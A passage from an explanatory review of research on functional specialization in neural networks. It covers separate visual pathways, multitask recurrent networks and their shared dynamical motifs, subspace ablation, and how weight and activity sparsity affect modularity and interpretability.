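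Bakhtiari, who was not involved, told The Transmitter in *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the two theories "were looking at the same thing but at different [timepoints]". Johannes Fahrenfort, also an outside researcher, was less sure that the switch in neural code marks a move from detecting a face to identifying it. If it does, the monkey recordings fit the network results fairly well, because general object features are enough to detect a face, while telling faces apart takes something more specific. But VGG16 and AlexNet process each image in a single pass, so they cannot reproduce a unit that changes its code partway through its response.

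### When separate pathways help

A network may also have to answer two questions about the same picture, such as what an object is and where it is. Neuroscientists have long linked the first question to a lower, or ventral, pathway in the visual brain and the second to an upper, or dorsal, one. In *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, Han and Sereno (2024) review their own simulations of why a brain might keep these pathways separate.

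In one experiment, researchers trained a network with two pathways on pictures containing several items of clothing. One pathway learned to identify the items and the other to locate them. The researchers then froze both pathways and trained shared layers to combine their outputs. This network learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a network with a single pathway, and its advantage grew with the number of items in the picture.

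Networks trained on faces and objects may develop separate pathways because these need fewer weights. Suppose one layer of 200 units feeds another layer of 200. Connecting them fully takes 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights. If both layers are divided into two pathways of 100 units, each pathway needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights, for a total of 20,000. With half as many weights to set, the divided network is easier to train on a limited number of examples. Connections between the pathways would add weights and reduce this advantage.

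This is an argument for building in separate pathways, but it does not show that training would produce them. The two pathways had fewer weights than the single one, and each had learned one task in isolation before they were combined, which protects them from interference during training. Either difference could explain the higher accuracy.

In another simulation, Han and Sereno trained two unconnected networks, one to identify objects and one to report their position and orientation. A classifier could recover some spatial information from the identity network and some identity information from the spatial one. Each network retained more of the information that was useful for its own task. The identity network, for example, retained more about orientation than about location. Shape information in the brain's spatial pathway therefore need not have come from the other pathway, and its presence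 there does not prove that the pathways share their work.

It is less clear whether separate pathways always help. In preliminary simulations, Han and Sereno found that they did for every pair of tasks tried among identity, brightness, orientation and location. In an older simulation they review, two pathways did better when both had enough units, which implies that dividing a small network can leave one task with too few. The face and object network, they note, performed well with a single pathway. They speculate that this was because identifying faces and identifying objects are the same goal applied to two kinds of picture, whereas identity and location are different goals. The ablations complicate this explanation because they showed that the network had separated most of its later filters, so it may have done well with one pathway because it could form two within it.

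*Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping* (Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann, 2026) removed one of the confounds by comparing one-pathway and two-pathway networks with matched capacity. The networks were trained on about 150,000 images of some 450 three-dimensional objects, and their tasks were to classify each object and select where to grasp it. The two-pathway network used the same early layers for both tasks and separate late layers for each.

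Networks with separate late layers learned grasping faster, and their categorization was no worse. Separation had a narrower benefit for final performance. When tested on new viewpoints or new objects from familiar categories, both the one-pathway and two-pathway networks improved more at grasping than a network trained on grasping alone. Only the two-pathway network kept this advantage on entirely new categories.

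The researchers also compared the two tasks' gradients during training. Separate pathways in the late layers reduced interference between the tasks, while the shared early layers still benefited both. Dobs and colleagues' network developed a similar structure without built-in pathways, with the least separation in its early layers and the most in its last convolutional layer.

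## Experiments with recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

The filters in Dobs and colleagues' network had only two tasks to specialize in. A network that learns many tasks can also dedicate units to steps that several tasks share, such as remembering a direction. In 2019, a team of neuroscientists looked for both kinds of specialization in a single recurrent network that had learned 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments.

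### Twenty tasks in one network

Each task shows the network one or two stimuli, and each stimulus is a direction on a circle. The network must point in the correct direction at the correct time, or hold still. There are five families of tasks:

- **Go:** point in the direction of the stimulus.
- **Anti:** point in the opposite direction.
- **Decision-making:** point toward the stronger of two stimuli that appear together.
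- **Delayed decision-making:** make the same comparison with a delay between the stimuli.
- **Matching:** compare two successive stimuli and respond only if they match, or only if they don't.

Stimuli arrive through two channels, which stand for features such as motion and color. In the context-dependent tasks, both channels carry stimuli and the network has to ignore one channel.

The network had 256 recurrent units, which used the softplus function, log(1 + *e*ˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU that never goes below zero. It had 20 rule inputs, one for each task, and the input for the current task stayed on throughout the trial. Training mixed the tasks at random and adjusted all the weights.

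### Task variance

To find out which units served which tasks, the team ran the trained network on many stimuli from one task, with the noise in its units switched off. They calculated how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli at each moment, then averaged this over the trial to get the unit's task variance. A unit that responds identically to every stimulus has zero task variance, however active it is. This includes units that only signal which task is under way.

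Fractional task variance compares a unit's variance in two tasks:

( *TV*(A) − *TV*(B) ) / ( *TV*(A) + *TV*(B) )

Suppose a unit's task variance is 0.45 in the basic Anti task and 0.05 in a decision-making task. Its fractional task variance is (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.8, so it carries stimulus information mainly in the Anti task. Like the ablation index, this ratio discards the size of the effect, but it measures how a unit responds rather than how much the network's performance depends on that unit.

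Plotting this value for every unit shows how two tasks share the network. The team found several patterns.

| Pair of tasks | Values across units | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Anti and decision-making | Peaks near −1 and 1 | Mostly separate units |
| Decision-making with and without a delay | Strongly skewed, with no units exclusive to the version without a delay | One task uses a subset of the other's units |
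| Decision-making with one channel and with a second channel to ignore | One broad peak around 0 | Overlapping units |
| Attending to channel 1 and attending to channel 2 | Peaks near −1, 0 and 1 | A private group for each task and a shared group |

### Ablating the clusters

The team grouped units by their pattern of variance across all 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters. They then disabled each cluster and measured performance on every task. One cluster mattered mainly for the Anti family, and two others each mattered for decisions about one channel. Another was selective in decision-making both with and without a delay. Most clusters therefore served a step that several tasks share rather than a single task.

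Each of the two context-dependent tasks relied on both a private group and the shared group. Disabling the private group for either channel ruined performance on the task that required attention to that channel and left the other tasks intact, which is a double dissociation. Disabling the shared group impaired all the decision-making tasks.

The weights explain this pattern. Each private group received input from its own channel and passed it to the shared group, which made the decision. The rule input for attending to channel 2 silenced the channel 1 group through strong negative weights. Flesch and colleagues' networks developed the same kind of gate for their two tasks.

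### Effect of the activation function

The team next trained 256 networks with every combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two kinds of starting weights, four penalties on weights and four on activity. The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest values their method allowed.

The activation function had the largest effect. Over 80 percent of networks with softplus or ReLU units formed more than five clusters. About 80 percent of those with tanh or rectified tanh units had the minimum of two. Tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1, and rectified tanh replaces its negative values with zero.

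No ordinary recurrent network with either tanh function learned all 20 tasks. The tanh networks that succeeded all had a gated architecture, in which extra signals control how quickly each unit changes. Gating alone probably doesn't explain the missing clusters, because it had much less effect in networks with softplus or ReLU units.

Whittington and colleagues' theory explains only part of this. It predicts separate units when activity cannot fall below zero and large activity is penalized. The results for softplus and ReLU, which meet the first condition, and for tanh, which does not, fit the theory. But rectified tanh also cannot fall below zero, and networks that used it formed few clusters. The activity penalty also made little difference, although it applied to absolute activity and the theory concerns squared activity.

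Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, did penalize squared activity, and their results fit the theory better. For each unit, they counted the variances below 15 percent of that unit's largest variance. Most units varied in only a few parts of the tasks in networks with non-negative units, including rectified tanh, but not in tanh networks. The two experiments used different penalties and different measures of specialization, so they do not show whether the floor at zero or the flattening at high activity matters more.

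### Shared dynamical motifs

Driscoll and colleagues used simplified versions of 15 of the tasks to study why disabling a cluster affects some tasks but not others. They explain this by how a recurrent network's activity changes over time. While the input stays constant, activity often moves toward a fixed point, a pattern at which it stops changing. The arrangement of fixed points determines what the network computes.

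In one task, MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, waits after it disappears and then points in that direction.

1. While the stimulus is on, activity moves toward a fixed point that depends on the direction.
2. When the stimulus disappears, activity settles on a ring of fixed points. Each place on the ring stands for one direction, so the network remembers the direction by staying in place.
3. During the delay, the ring lies in a subspace that the output weights ignore, so the network remembers without responding.
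4. At the signal to respond, the ring rotates into directions that the output weights read, and the network points.

The researchers call a recurring arrangement like this a dynamical motif. In MemoryAnti, the network must point in the opposite direction after the delay. To test whether the network used the same ring for this task, they blended the two tasks' rule inputs in steps of 5 percent and located the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly from its position in one task to that in the other, which suggests that the network used the same ring for both. The tasks differed mainly while the stimulus was on, when activity moved toward a different fixed point in each.

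The test found no shared motif in other pairs of tasks. For example, the relevant fixed point jumped abruptly when the inputs were blended between a task that required an immediate response toward the stimulus and one that required a delayed response away from it. A different way of blending the inputs might have revealed a smooth path, so the test is better at showing that two tasks share a motif than that they don't.

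Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise, and found that they still shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. The researchers attribute it to the steps that the tasks have in common, and say that the dynamics of gradient descent may also contribute. In Saxe and colleagues' neural race, a shared pathway learns from more examples than a dedicated one, which shows how gradient descent could favor sharing.

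### Clusters by step and transfer to new tasks

Driscoll and colleagues then measured variance separately for each period of each task. Units clustered by step, with one cluster for delayed responses from memory, for example, and another for immediate reactions. Disabling the delayed-response cluster impaired only tasks that included a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the network still processed the stimulus almost normally, but its ring barely rotated toward the output. Disabling the cluster for Anti stimuli left MemoryPro nearly unchanged.

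The boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. The researchers sometimes had to disable two neighboring clusters together to remove one motif. How specialized a cluster looks also depends on which tasks are compared. The cluster for delayed responses looks highly specialized when MemoryPro is compared with an immediate-response task, but not when MemoryPro is compared with MemoryAnti.

If a network already has the motifs that a new task needs, it should only have to learn how to combine them. To test this, the researchers trained networks on some of the tasks, froze their weights, and then taught them MemoryAnti by training only the weights from a new rule input. A network of 256 units has 256 of these input weights and more than 65,000 weights between units.

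| Earlier training | Learning MemoryAnti |
|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Fast |
| Two tasks that together supply the Anti and memory motifs | About as fast |
| Two tasks that supply the memory motif but not the Anti motif | Slow and variable |
| None | Much slower, or failed |

These results come from five networks in each condition. When the researchers held out each of the other tasks in turn, the network's previous learning helped early in training on most of them. The two tasks that required matching or opposite directions had steps that no other task used, and networks learned them less well by training only some of their weights than by training all of them.

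### Finding separate subspaces

Driscoll and colleagues suggested that tanh networks also have clusters, but that these do not line up with individual units. Saha and colleagues tested this with ablation. They trained new softplus and tanh networks, each with 256 units, on 11 of the tasks. Both kinds reached over 95 percent accuracy on every task.

Their method multiplies the list of unit activities by a matrix *Q* and divides the result into three blocks, one for each of two tasks and one for everything else. The researchers search for a *Q* that lets a linear readout produce each task's correct output from that task's block alone. They then run the network on new trials. At every time step, they set one block to zero, use the inverse of *Q* to convert back to unit activities, and let the network continue.

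*Q* can be a regrouping of whole units, a rotation or a general invertible map, as described earlier. Each kind of map includes the one before it as a special case.

A two-unit example shows why rotation may not be enough. Suppose unit 1 carries *a* + *b* and unit 2 carries *b*. Removing *a* alone means deleting the direction (1, 0), and removing *b* alone means deleting (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, but a rotation can only align its blocks with directions at right angles. An invertible map can use unit 1 minus unit 2, which equals *a*, as one coordinate and unit 2, which equals *b*, as the other. Setting either coordinate to zero then removes one variable and leaves the other unchanged.

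Saha and colleagues compared the basic Anti task with a basic decision-making task, which share no computational steps. In the softplus network, 74 percent of units had a fractional task variance above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30 percent in the tanh network. The table gives their double dissociation score after ablation.

| Parts disabled | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
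| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network's score of zero was not caused by a poor choice of units, because a search for the best grouping reached only 0.08. The network kept the two tasks partly separate, but along directions that combine multiple units. The softplus network scored slightly lower with the general map than with rotation. Because the general map can do anything a rotation can, this drop shows that the search does not always find the best solution.

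The tanh result is weaker than it appears, because 0.47 is the highest score across all the block sizes and stretching limits the researchers tried, and it comes from only one pair of tasks. In the two other pairs they tested, the tasks shared a comparison between stimuli, and the general map never scored above 0.052 in either kind of network. This fits Driscoll and colleagues' account, because removing a shared motif should harm both tasks.

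### Whether the map could create the separation

The map only determines which directions to delete, but with 256 units there are many to choose from, so the search might find a double dissociation by chance.

Saha and colleagues checked for this in a different experiment with ten tanh networks that judged either the motion or the color of a stimulus. A general linear map separated the two judgments, but groups of units and rotation did not.

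| Subspace disabled | Motion accuracy | Color accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Color | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The average score in the control experiment was 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Flexibility alone was therefore not enough to create the separation in these networks. The separation was incomplete, since the remaining directions supported both judgments (last row of the table).

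In the same networks, finding information in a direction was not enough to show that the network needed that direction. One direction tracked motion closely and another tracked color, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

They did not repeat the shuffled-answer test on the 11-task networks. The low scores for related tasks show that the search can fail on these networks, but because those tasks share a computation, their results don't show how high a score the search might produce by chance for unrelated tasks. The rule inputs could also contribute to the scores. These inputs put the network in a different state for each task, so a block might partly capture the task's identity, and removing that block could disrupt the task without removing the computation.

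### Syntax and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in three small language models. They represented each sentence by the average activity across its tokens in the model's second-to-last layer. They trained a map with two output blocks, one to group paraphrases and one to group sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words.

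They tested the map on 627 new sentences. In the syntax test, each block ranked 71 candidates by similarity to the original sentence. One candidate had the same structure as the original, and the other 70 were paraphrases of it. The meaning test used one paraphrase and 70 sentences with the same structure. The score is the success rate of the block meant for that test minus the other block's success rate, divided by the first rate. A score of 0 means the blocks did equally well, and 1 means only the intended block succeeded.

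| Model | Test | Reordered units | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

These scores count only cases in which the top-ranked sentence was correct. Sorting units into two groups separated syntax from meaning poorly, while rotation and general maps did much better. The researchers did not test the language model with either subspace disabled, so the result shows that a linear map can find information about syntax and meaning in different directions, but not that the model uses those directions for different purposes.

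The map could more easily create the apparent separation here than in the recurrent networks, because it is trained to make each block draw the same distinction that the test then measures. Using new sentences rules out simple memorization. However, paraphrases often share words, as Saha and colleagues point out, so the meaning block may partly detect shared vocabulary. When they shuffled the labels for an image model, the separation almost disappeared, but they did not run this control on the language models. Applying the same method to an untrained language model would help show how much of the separation comes from the sentences themselves.

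### Interference in a shared population

Two tasks can interfere even when their subspaces hardly overlap. Theorists have shown this in a model of recurrent networks that they construct directly, without training. Each task has its own weight matrix, which produces activity in only a few dimensions, and the network's weights are a weighted sum of these matrices:

*W* = *D*₁*W*₁ + *D*₂*W*₂ + … + *Dₚ**Wₚ*

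Here *D* is the strength of each task and *P* is the number of tasks. Every task uses the whole population of neurons, but the tasks' subspaces are nearly orthogonal.

Tasks with orthogonal subspaces would run independently in a linear network, but they interfere in this model because its neurons saturate. Strong activity in one task therefore weakens all the others. When a tanh neuron's other input is zero, the slope of tanh is 1 and the neuron passes on a small signal at full strength. If another task has already pushed the neuron's input to 1, the slope is only 0.42, so the same signal has less than half the effect.

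The theorists combined a task that produced a repeating cycle with one that held either of two values in memory. Each task worked alone, but when they made the cycle stronger, it continued almost unchanged and the memory faded. This interference happens even in an infinitely large network, where the two tasks' subspaces don't overlap. It requires the tasks to share neurons, so dedicating different units to each task would prevent it, but using separate subspaces within the same units would not.

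A second problem arises when a network holds many tasks. Their subspaces overlap slightly by chance, and together these overlaps produce chaotic activity that eventually overwhelms every task. This happens at a fixed ratio of tasks to neurons, so the number of tasks a network can hold grows in proportion to its size.

A small increase in one task's strength *D* can let that task run while suppressing the others. Sending input into the task's subspace does not work in this model, because the input reduces the response to every task equally. Rule inputs in the trained softplus networks avoid this problem by silencing particular groups of units. The model has no distinct groups to silence, because it draws all its neurons' connections from one bell-shaped distribution. It also assumes that tasks have no steps in common, so it describes pairs such as Anti and decision-making better than tasks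 that share a motif.

### Learning tasks in sequence

The 2019 team also trained networks on one task after another, using a method that protects weights important to earlier tasks. Most units in these networks contributed to both context-dependent tasks, and only a few contributed mainly to one. Networks in which only some of the weights could change gave a similar result. The reason may be that a network with protected weights has to learn new tasks using existing units and cannot reorganize them freely. Li and Deza's branched networks also specialized less when they trained longer on one task before switching.

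Neurons in the frontal cortex of monkeys performing similar tasks resembled units in the sequentially trained networks. The team suggests that adult brains balance new learning against keeping old memories, and so may not reach the most specialized solution. Noise in the recordings could also make neurons look more mixed, because it adds variance in both tasks and moves the fractional task variance toward zero.

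### What the rule inputs and task design contribute

The rule input specifies the task throughout the trial, so the network never has to work it out or remember it. It can also directly switch groups of units on and off. In one test, the 2019 team gave a network the rule input for Anti, plus the one for delayed Go, minus the one for ordinary Go. The network then performed delayed Anti, although it had not received that task's usual rule input. A similar combination failed for one of the matching tasks.

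Clusters may form even without a separate input for every task. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) describes a network that receives task instructions and sequences of images. Its units also formed clusters according to their variance across tasks. However, this analysis of activity was preliminary, and the network still received an explicit instruction.

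According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which uses the 15-task set, inputs stay constant within each phase of a task and change abruptly between phases, so researchers can find a separate set of fixed points for each phase. Driscoll and colleagues caution that their method may not describe tasks with continuously changing inputs well. The tasks also combine a few steps, such as remembering, comparing and reversing a direction, so clusters that match those steps partly reflect how the researchers designed the tasks.

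The mix of training examples also matters. Both the 2019 team and Driscoll and colleagues showed their networks the two context-dependent tasks five times as often as the others. Without this oversampling, networks tended to ignore the rule and combine both channels, which still gave the right answer about 75 percent of the time. That solution doesn't require separate groups of units that each select one channel.

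## Experiments that make connections or activity scarce within one network

Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks used the same motifs for different tasks even when they had far more units than they needed, so spare units alone do not make a network separate its tasks. Other researchers have tested whether scarcity does, by limiting the number of connections, the amount of activity or the number of units within a single network. These limits affect training in different ways.

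Researchers limit connections by forcing most weights to zero or by penalizing nonzero weights. The penalty pushes every weight toward zero at each training step, so a weight stays nonzero only if it lowers the error enough to offset the push.

Researchers limit activity by penalizing it, or by keeping only the *k* most active units in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A unit set to zero for a training example contributes nothing to the output, so that example doesn't change its weights. Each unit then learns only from inputs that activate it strongly, which can make it more selective, but a unit that is never among the *k* most active learns nothing.

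A limit on the number of units rules out some solutions, such as giving each feature its own unit when there are more features than units, but it adds no term to the gradient.

According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, limiting activity (activation sparsity) means that each feature is active only occasionally, while limiting connections (weight sparsity) means that, if each unit counts as a feature, most features are not connected to one another.

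### Why an L1 penalty removes weights

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. Suppose that, without a penalty, the best value for a weight *w* is *a*. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimizes

½(*w* − *a*)² + λ|*w*| for L1, or ½(*w* − *a*)² + λ*w*² for L2

For a positive *a*, the L1 solution is *a* − λ, or zero if *a* is smaller than λ. The L2 solution is *a* / (1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.2:

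| Best value without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

The L1 penalty pushes a weight toward zero with the same strength however small the weight is, so weak weights reach zero. The L2 push is 2λ*w*, which fades as the weight shrinks. If these two weights connect one hidden unit to two tasks, L1 leaves the unit connected only to the first task, while L2 weakens both connections but keeps their ratio at ten to one.

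L1 also distinguishes the aligned two-unit network described earlier from the rotated one. Across the connections into and out of the units, the aligned network has four weights of 1 and the rotated network has eight of about 0.71. The squares add up to 4 in both networks, but the absolute values add up to 4 in the aligned network and 5.66 in the rotated one.

An L1 penalty can also favor sharing, because computing an intermediate result once for two tasks takes fewer weights than computing it twice. The potential to save weights doesn't always determine whether a network separates tasks, since Whittington and colleagues saw no separation in simulations with a similar penalty on weights.

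### Five rules in one network

Shi and colleagues tested these penalties on a network with three layers of 300 ReLU units. The network received two strings of seven binary digits, *a* and *b*, and learned five rules: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). For every input, it had to give all five answers at once, using a separate block of seven outputs for each rule.

The researchers scored each weight by the average squared change in each rule's outputs when they silenced it. For each rule, they selected the top quarter of the weights in each layer, leaving out any with a negligible effect. They then calculated how concentrated each selected weight's importance was:

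( sum of *p*ᵣ² − 1/5 ) / ( 1 − 1/5 )

Here *p*ᵣ is the share of the weight's importance that belongs to rule *r*. A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally for two scores 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five scores 0. The specialization score *M* is the average of these scores over weights, with more important weights counting for more.

Without a penalty, the median *M* in the deepest of the three hidden layers was 0.277 at the end of training. A weak L1 penalty raised it to 0.481, and one five times as strong raised it to 0.883. A weight scores 0.883 if about 95 percent of its importance belongs to one rule and the rest is spread evenly over the other four. Specialization developed gradually. With the stronger penalty, the median was 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the training data and reached 0.883 only after 5,000. Doubling the penalty again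 made little difference to the final score. (For these scores, the researchers estimated each weight's effect from gradients instead of silencing it.)

Compared with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty left many more weights in each rule's subnetwork, preserved less of the rule's accuracy and produced less specialization in the deeper layers. The one-weight calculation predicts this, but Shi and colleagues used the same coefficient for both penalties, which makes the L1 push ten times as strong as the L2 push at a weight of 0.05, for example. Some of the difference may therefore come from the penalty's strength instead of its form. Comparing L1 and L2 networks with equal accuracy, each at its best strength, would separate the two explanations.

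The first layer remained mostly shared under every penalty. The researchers suggest that early weights act on inputs common to all the rules, where the features useful for different rules are hard to tell apart, and that later layers make these features easier to separate. Sharing early features also saves connections, since *a*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) both depend on *a*.

The separate output blocks contribute to this pattern. A weight into the outputs for *ab* cannot affect the other four rules, so the last layer of weights is specialized by design. Once L1 has removed a hidden unit's weaker output connections, every weight into that unit may matter for only one rule. The increase in *M* still shows an effect of the penalty, because the unpenalized networks had the same output blocks. However, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the rules shared their outputs.

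The output blocks also weaken the retention test, in which the researchers kept one rule's subnetwork and silenced all other weights. This silenced the weights into the other rules' outputs, so accuracy on those rules would almost inevitably drop, however much the rules share in the hidden layers. It is more informative that, under the stronger L1 penalty, a small subnetwork kept nearly all of the full network's accuracy on its own rule.

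Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in a tiny transformer with two blocks, which read *a* and *b* as two tokens. Transformers, the design behind most language models, alternate ordinary layers with attention layers, which move information between tokens. In 23 training runs, keeping a rule's weights preserved that rule better than the others. All 23 runs used an L1 penalty, so they show that selective subnetworks can exist in a transformer, but not that the penalty produced them.

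The subnetworks could also work in new combinations. The researchers fed the addition subnetwork's answer, together with *a*, into the multiplication subnetwork to compute *a*(*a* + *b*). With the two strongest penalties, the combined subnetworks matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on this calculation without retraining. Recombination also worked without a penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger.

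### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) imposed a stricter limit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. They tightened this limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. At most points in the network, the models also kept only a quarter of their activations.

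The researchers wrote 20 simple tests, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each test, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activity. When a sparse model and an ordinary, dense one performed equally well on the training text, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Disabling a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

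The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe in full. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and the sign of another unit's activity distinguishes single from double. An attention layer then copies this information to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine. The other 32 may serve other purposes. The researchers found that only some units in their circuits had the same meaning throughout the training text.

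Two tasks could each have a small circuit and still rely on the same dozen units. To establish functional specialization, researchers would have to disable one task's circuit and test the network on the other tasks. In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several units that also did other work, though less so than in dense models.

At a fixed total size, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because the hardware is built for dense calculations. The researchers do not expect models of this kind to match the most capable ones.

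*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on three tasks in small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but on the third the advantage was smaller and one of the three sparse models had none. Drori also questioned the method for finding circuits, because it found one of about 30 units for a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun. Some units also had a different role in the circuit than in the full model. A small circuit therefore shows what a few units can do when the rest are frozen, which may differ from what they normally do.

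In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this search by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed a rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. If the rule is good, the first restoration recovers at least three-quarters of the lost performance and the second recovers at most a quarter.

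| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, children's stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights, general text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, and it suggests that scarce connections make a weight more likely to matter only in a describable kind of context. Dense models had very few weights whose removal made a large difference, which makes it harder to find a reliable rule for when a weight matters. However, weights in the sparse models were still more likely to have such a rule when compared with dense-model weights whose removal had effects of similar size. Most weights had no reliable rule even in the sparse models.

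### Keeping most units silent

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activity rather than connections. They trained five-layer language models on simple stories and varied the number of units in each layer and the number that could be active. In their main model, each layer had 8,192 ReLU units but kept only the eight most active for each token.

A language model described the text that activated a unit most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. The prediction score measured how specific the unit's responses were. Guessing would score 0.5.

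| Model | Units per layer | Active units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, equal performance on text | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Most of the improvement came from the limit on activity, since extra units alone raised the score only from 0.565 to 0.667. In the sparse model, one unit responded to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. The limit made the model slightly worse at predicting text, but adding units could compensate. According to the researchers' fitted formula, a model with eight active units instead of 64 needs about 2.3 times as many total units to perform equally well.

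These scores describe responses, but the researchers also disabled units. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping 11 units and silencing the rest preserved 95 percent of that probability, while silencing only those 11 reduced it to a fifth of its original value. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 units or fewer were enough to preserve 95 percent. Like the sparse-weight circuits, these results show that a few units handle each prompt, but they don't show that different kinds of prompt use different units.

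### More specific or only quieter

Lower activity makes a unit more specific only if the activity falls by a larger proportion on one task than on the other. Suppose a unit's average squared activity is 4 on task A and 4 on task B. Halving its activity everywhere reduces both figures to 1, and half of the total still comes from each task. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes lower activity from greater specificity by measuring the fraction of a unit's total squared activity that comes from one group of inputs.

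Some units in sparse networks are dead, meaning they stay inactive whatever the input. Dead units lower average activity without making any other unit more specific. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with an L1 penalty on activity. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30 percent of units were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens, which did not noticeably harm performance. Korznikov and colleagues reset inactive units every 1,000 steps, and only 3.5 percent of units in their main model were dead.

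The same few units can also be the most active on every task. *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space* (2022) describes this risk in networks that learn tasks in sequence and keep only their most active units. It proposes randomly silencing units between tasks in a way that encourages each task to use different ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) instead gives each unit a separate signal identifying the task. Scarce activity limits how many units each task can use, and the signal changes which units are most active. In networks that learned ten tasks, this led different tasks to use different groups of units.

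A ReLU also silences units, but it doesn't force different tasks to silence different units, and Whittington and colleagues' simulations also needed penalties on activity and weights to separate variables. Anthropic's *softmax linear units* describes another activation function, which made more units in a language model interpretable with little or no loss of performance. However, it may have done so by "hiding" other features, which became even harder to interpret.

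Sparse activity can also result from learning tasks rather than cause it. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports sparsity of around 90 percent in recurrent networks trained on many tasks, with nothing to encourage it. Gao and colleagues found that limiting connections also made activity sparser. Adding a mild limit on activity improved the trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality, but a severe limit made it worse.

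### Why scarcity separates some functions and mixes others

Béna and Goodman found that when two modules each received both digits, they divided the work if they were small, so a shortage of units seemed to produce specialization. In toy models of superposition, by contrast, a shortage of units makes features share units. The experiments differ in where units are scarce and in how often the functions are needed together.

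Suppose a network has one unit for two features, *a* and *b*. Each is independently present (1) with probability *p* and otherwise absent (0). The network can dedicate the unit to *a* and always guess the average value, *p*, for *b*. Its average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). Alternatively, the unit can carry *a* − *b*, where a positive value means that *a* is present and a negative value means that *b* is. The network then makes an error only when both features are present and cancel out, so its average squared error is 2*p*².

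| Chance that each feature is present | Error with a dedicated unit | Error with a shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Sharing is better when *p* is below one-third. If the features never occur together, sharing causes no errors. If errors on *a* count ten times as much as errors on *b*, sharing is better only when *p* is below one-twelfth, so important features are more likely to keep their own unit.

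Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were moderately rare, each unit still served one feature. As features became rarer, a few units began to serve many unimportant ones, while the most important features tended to keep their own units. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), features interfere little when there are nearly enough units and much more when there are far too few.

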